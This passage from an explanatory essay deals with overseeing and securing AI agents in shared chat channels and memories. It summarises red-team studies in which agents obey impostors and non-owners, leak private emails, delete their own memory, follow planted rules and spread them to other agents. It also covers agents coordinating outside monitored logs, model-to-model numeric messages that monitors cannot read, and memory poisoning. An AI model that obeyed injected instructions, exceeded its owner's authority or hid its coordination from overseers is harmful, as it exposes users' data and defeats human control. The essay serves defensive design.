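Monitoring also misses anything agents share through unwatched channels. The agents in July had used another board about five hours before the main one began, and some exchanged files through outside services. If OpenAI had given them an official log and watched only that, they could have planned the attack elsewhere without mentioning it in the log. This is a good reason to monitor the agents' actions as well as their messages, as OpenAI now intends to do wherever a model can use tools.

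People in a chat channel can notice things that nobody wrote a rule for. The lawyer in Anthropic's marketing channel saw that Claude was passing on questions it could have answered, which no alarm would have caught. A team could therefore have software watch the full log while agents post plans, exceptions and requests for approval in chat, where people can read them and stop the work. The agents would partly decide what to post, so the software would have to check for serious actions that never appeared in the chat.

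All of this assumes that agents write to one another in words. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it uses to calculate its next word, and some researchers have built agents that pass such numbers directly to one another. The receiving agent can then use information that the sender would have left out of a written summary, and neither has to spend time writing or reading. This requires access to the inside of the models, so it can't happen through an ordinary chat channel or issue tracker.

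The exchange could still leave a complete record, since a computer can store the numbers. But people couldn't read it, unlike the sentences that the moderator of the German wiki had to interpret, and a monitor that looks for suspicious words would find none. Overseers would have to judge the agents only by what they do or rely on a tool to translate the numbers, and the tool could be wrong.

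## Who may write to the channel and whose instructions agents follow

People can watch a channel closely and still lose control of an agent in it if someone else gives it orders. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a colleague's question and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts it should obey. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, therefore call prompt injection a structural feature of such agents rather than a fixable bug. Software can check which account sent a message, but that solves only part of the problem. If a staff member forwards a stranger's email to an agent, the message comes from a trusted account but may still contain the stranger's instructions.

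A chat program usually admits more writers than a log built for agents. The college's chat might include staff, student assistants and outside contractors, and anyone can write to an agent that has an email address. Only the team's agents write to a purpose-built log, but they also read web pages and emails. If one of them copies hostile text into the log, every other agent may mistake it for a teammate's finding.

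### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues set up six agents in early 2026 and invited researchers to try to break them, which twenty did over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, a memory and messaging services. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer and an owner, who had set it up and was supposed to be in charge of it. The agents talked to people and to one another on Discord and by email. They could run commands on their computers and rewrite their own instructions.

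The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, ran commands and disclosed files for a researcher who had no authority over them. An agent called Ash gave another researcher, who claimed to be short of time, a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number that appeared in one of its owner's emails, but when the researcher asked for the email itself, Jarvis sent it with the number and the bank details still in it. Jarvis seems to have reacted to how the request was worded rather than to who was asking.

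Ash also obeyed a researcher who impersonated its owner. When the researcher adopted the owner's display name in a channel where Ash was already suspicious, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange and trusted the display name. It deleted its own memory files and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added harmful rules, and Ash followed them. It removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with a second agent without being asked.

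In other cases the agents behaved well. One refused to broadcast a hostile message to other agents, however the researcher disguised it. Another refused to forge the sender of an email. Jarvis, which had disclosed its owner's emails, wouldn't alter them on the server.

The same researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug recognized the pattern and warned Mira, though nobody had told them to compare notes. Mira decided to refuse such requests from then on. In this case a shared channel spread caution, much as Ash's document had spread bad rules.

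On another occasion, both agents correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Their agreement was less reassuring this time because they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the email said was stolen. If it had been stolen, the thief could have given the same answer.

The study shows that an outsider can take over an agent through ordinary conversation, without breaking into any computer. Several people tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The study can't establish how often agents fail or how the two models compare, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and didn't give every agent the same tests or record every failed attempt.

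### How a false entry spreads

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran a controlled test of what happens when a false claim gets into a shared memory. Over six rounds, six agents read invented sources, consulted the shared memory and proposed claims to add to it. A rule determined which claims went in. Another agent then answered a question using only the shared memory. The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models.

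When the memory held one false claim and no true one, the answering agent nearly always repeated it. Adding a true claim helped some models far more than others:

| Model | False claim alone | False claim beside a true one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 16% |

The last column includes answers that gave both claims. The high figures in the middle column are partly a result of the design, because the answering agent had no other source. It could still have declined to answer, as it did every time no claim had entered the memory.

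When every claim was admitted, the agent gave a false answer in 32% to 47% of the tests, depending on the model. The most successful rule admitted a claim only if it had new support from an official type of source and nothing contradicted it. This rule cut false answers to between 6% and 9%. But it relied on the source's label. When the researchers reworded a false claim and labeled it as coming from an official register, the agent repeated it 70% of the time.

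Such a rule can also exclude information a team needs. In set-ups where agents had to combine a background fact with later information, they gave no correct answers under the rule. At the college, it might well have excluded the colleague's remark that the build script will soon be removed, since a chat message isn't an official document.

Li and colleagues also switched off the agents' access to the shared memory while they worked. Agents running Claude Opus 5 then proposed about three quarters fewer claims, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. So the false claims came mainly from the sources. The shared memory added repetition, which could mislead a reader who judges a claim by how many agents support it.

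Falsehoods also spread through discussion. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports an experiment with a deceptive agent in which 83% of the agents that began with only the true evidence had picked up the false evidence by the next round. Only 38% of those that began with the false evidence picked up the true evidence.

These two experiments concern false facts, but hostile instructions can also spread, even among assistants that share no memory and never message one another. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), such instructions reached 60% to 80% of agents through documents that people exchanged. A team that gives each agent a private memory is therefore still at risk from the files its members share.

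### What each safeguard leaves open

Giving each agent its own account and passwords lets a company see what the agent did, limit what it can open, and shut it off without locking out a person. But it doesn't control who gives the agent instructions. Jarvis was allowed to open its owner's mailbox, so the researcher only had to ask it to. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it holds authority from one person and uses it for another.

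Agents can become confused deputies even without an attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory from the logins of 99 simulated users. Searches returned another user's login for 85% of the apps an agent needed, and only dividing the memory by user eliminated this. Agents rarely used the wrong login, at most 3 times in 60 tasks when the researchers did not alter the notes the search returned.

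The researchers then ran a harder test, in which they replaced the user's login with someone else's but presented it as the user's. Each of the seven models now used it in at least 28 of 35 runs. One agent bought the right earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine of the task's automatic checks, which didn't check whose card it used.

Naming the owner of each login in otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. A general instruction to use only the requester's logins worked much less well, leaving misuse in 13 to 25 of 35 runs with the three models So and colleagues tested. But when the notes named the wrong owner, misuse returned, in the worst case to 32 of 35 runs. So and colleagues conclude that the name must come from a session in which the software has verified the user, and that it should supplement access controls, not replace them.

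Recorded authorship is useful for findings too, since a team that discovers a misled agent can look up everything it wrote. But the author's name has to stay attached when entries are edited. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that when an agent condenses its memory, it can drop the source of a casual remark and make the remark look like an established fact. An entry with the correct author can still be false, for example if the researcher agent believes a hostile web page and records its claims as a finding.

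A company can also limit an agent to what the person asking is allowed to see. Slack tells developers that an agent shouldn't use a file to answer someone who can't open it. This rule depends on knowing who is asking, and the impostor who fooled Ash would have had the owner's access. The rule also doesn't settle what an agent may open when it starts work on a schedule instead of at someone's request. When one agent asks another, the request has to include the name of the person who made the original request. Otherwise a student assistant could get a confidential file by asking an agent with few rights to ask one with more.

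Boundaries around a whole workspace, like Anthropic's, keep outsiders out but do little to contain a mistake made inside. Everyone in the workspace can read what a misled agent writes, and anyone there may be able to direct an agent that can do more than they can.

Requiring approval for serious actions protects an owner only if the software sends the request to someone entitled to approve it. Ash asked for confirmation twice before wiping its local email set-up, but it asked the researcher who wanted the deletion, and its owner found out afterwards. The requirement also misses actions that don't usually look serious, such as sending a colleague an email they asked for.

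### A wide-access agent in a narrow channel

Suppose the college's scheduling agent can open staff medical notes, because it has to find ground-floor rooms for people who can't use the stairs. It also answers questions in a channel with twelve members, and only the head of department and two others may read those notes.

A student assistant asks why chemistry has moved to the ground floor. According to the notes, the lecturer is recovering from surgery. Under Slack's rule, the agent can't use the notes because the student assistant couldn't open them. It can say that the room changed on Monday and link to the new schedule. Even replying "I can't discuss medical matters" would reveal that the reason is medical. Ash made a similar mistake when it kept the content of a secret private but revealed that the secret existed.

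Then the head of department asks the same question in the same channel. She is allowed to read the notes, so a check on her permissions lets the agent open them. If the agent replies in the thread, the other nine members learn about the surgery. Slack therefore also tells developers to consider who else can see a reply, and to send private information only in a direct message, a private channel or a message that just one person can see. The software needs to check both what the asker is allowed to read and what everyone in the channel is allowed to read. If anyone at the college can join the channel later, the second check has to cover the whole college.

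Even so, if the agent records the reason for the move in a memory it uses for everyone, it may tell the student next week. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a research group's agent learns one scientist's methods, saves them in shared notes, and later reveals that scientist's unpublished work while summarizing what the group is doing. The agent saves whatever would help with future tasks and has no way to mark what is private.

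A simpler solution is to use two agents. One reads the medical notes and gives the scheduling system only the requirement "ground floor". The other agent, in the channel, never sees the reason, so nobody can talk it into revealing the reason. The drawback is that it can't tell the head of department either, so she has to open the notes herself.

### Mature controls or narrow rights

Workplace tools already have much of what these checks need. A chat program records which account sent each message and who belongs to each channel, and companies are used to removing access when people leave. Slack doesn't let workspace guests use its agents. A team that builds its own log has to set up these controls itself.

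But these controls depend on the discretion of the people who receive access. They restrict who can open the medical notes, but they don't prevent the head of department from discussing them in front of students. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents often failed to keep track of who could see what. One agent, Ash, once promised to reply only by email but posted the reply in a public channel. Agents can also fail to use the correct information when the tool has it. Discord had the impostor's real account ID in both channels, but Ash checked it in only one.

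An environment built for agents can give each agent narrower rights than most jobs allow. The researcher could read the build script and add findings to the log but change nothing else. The fixer could edit the script but not accept its own repair, and the tester could only run tests. A hostile web page that misled the researcher could still cause harm through a false finding, but it couldn't delete the old schedules directly.

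Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI agent workspace*, a design from a company that sells internet infrastructure, shows how much a builder has to supply. It

- verifies the sender before a chat message or email can start any work;
- keeps each workspace's files and conversations separate;
- stores passwords where the model can't read them;
- requires consent for sensitive operations;
- records which tools the agent used and what people approved.

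Agents can read Cloudflare's shared library of instructions but can't change it. If Ash's rules had been in such a library, the researcher couldn't have edited them afterwards. Cloudflare puts all these controls in the surrounding software and treats whatever the model writes as untrusted. But it has published no tests of the design, and a builder who leaves out one check may not notice until someone exploits the gap. Limiting agents' permissions also fails if they find another way to communicate, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

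A team can combine different sets of controls. Before the agent sees a question, the team's software could get the asker's identity and the channel's membership from Slack and use them to decide which files to load. The agents could work in an environment where each has only the rights its task requires. The college would still have to decide who may approve a deletion, and update the list of approvers when people change jobs.
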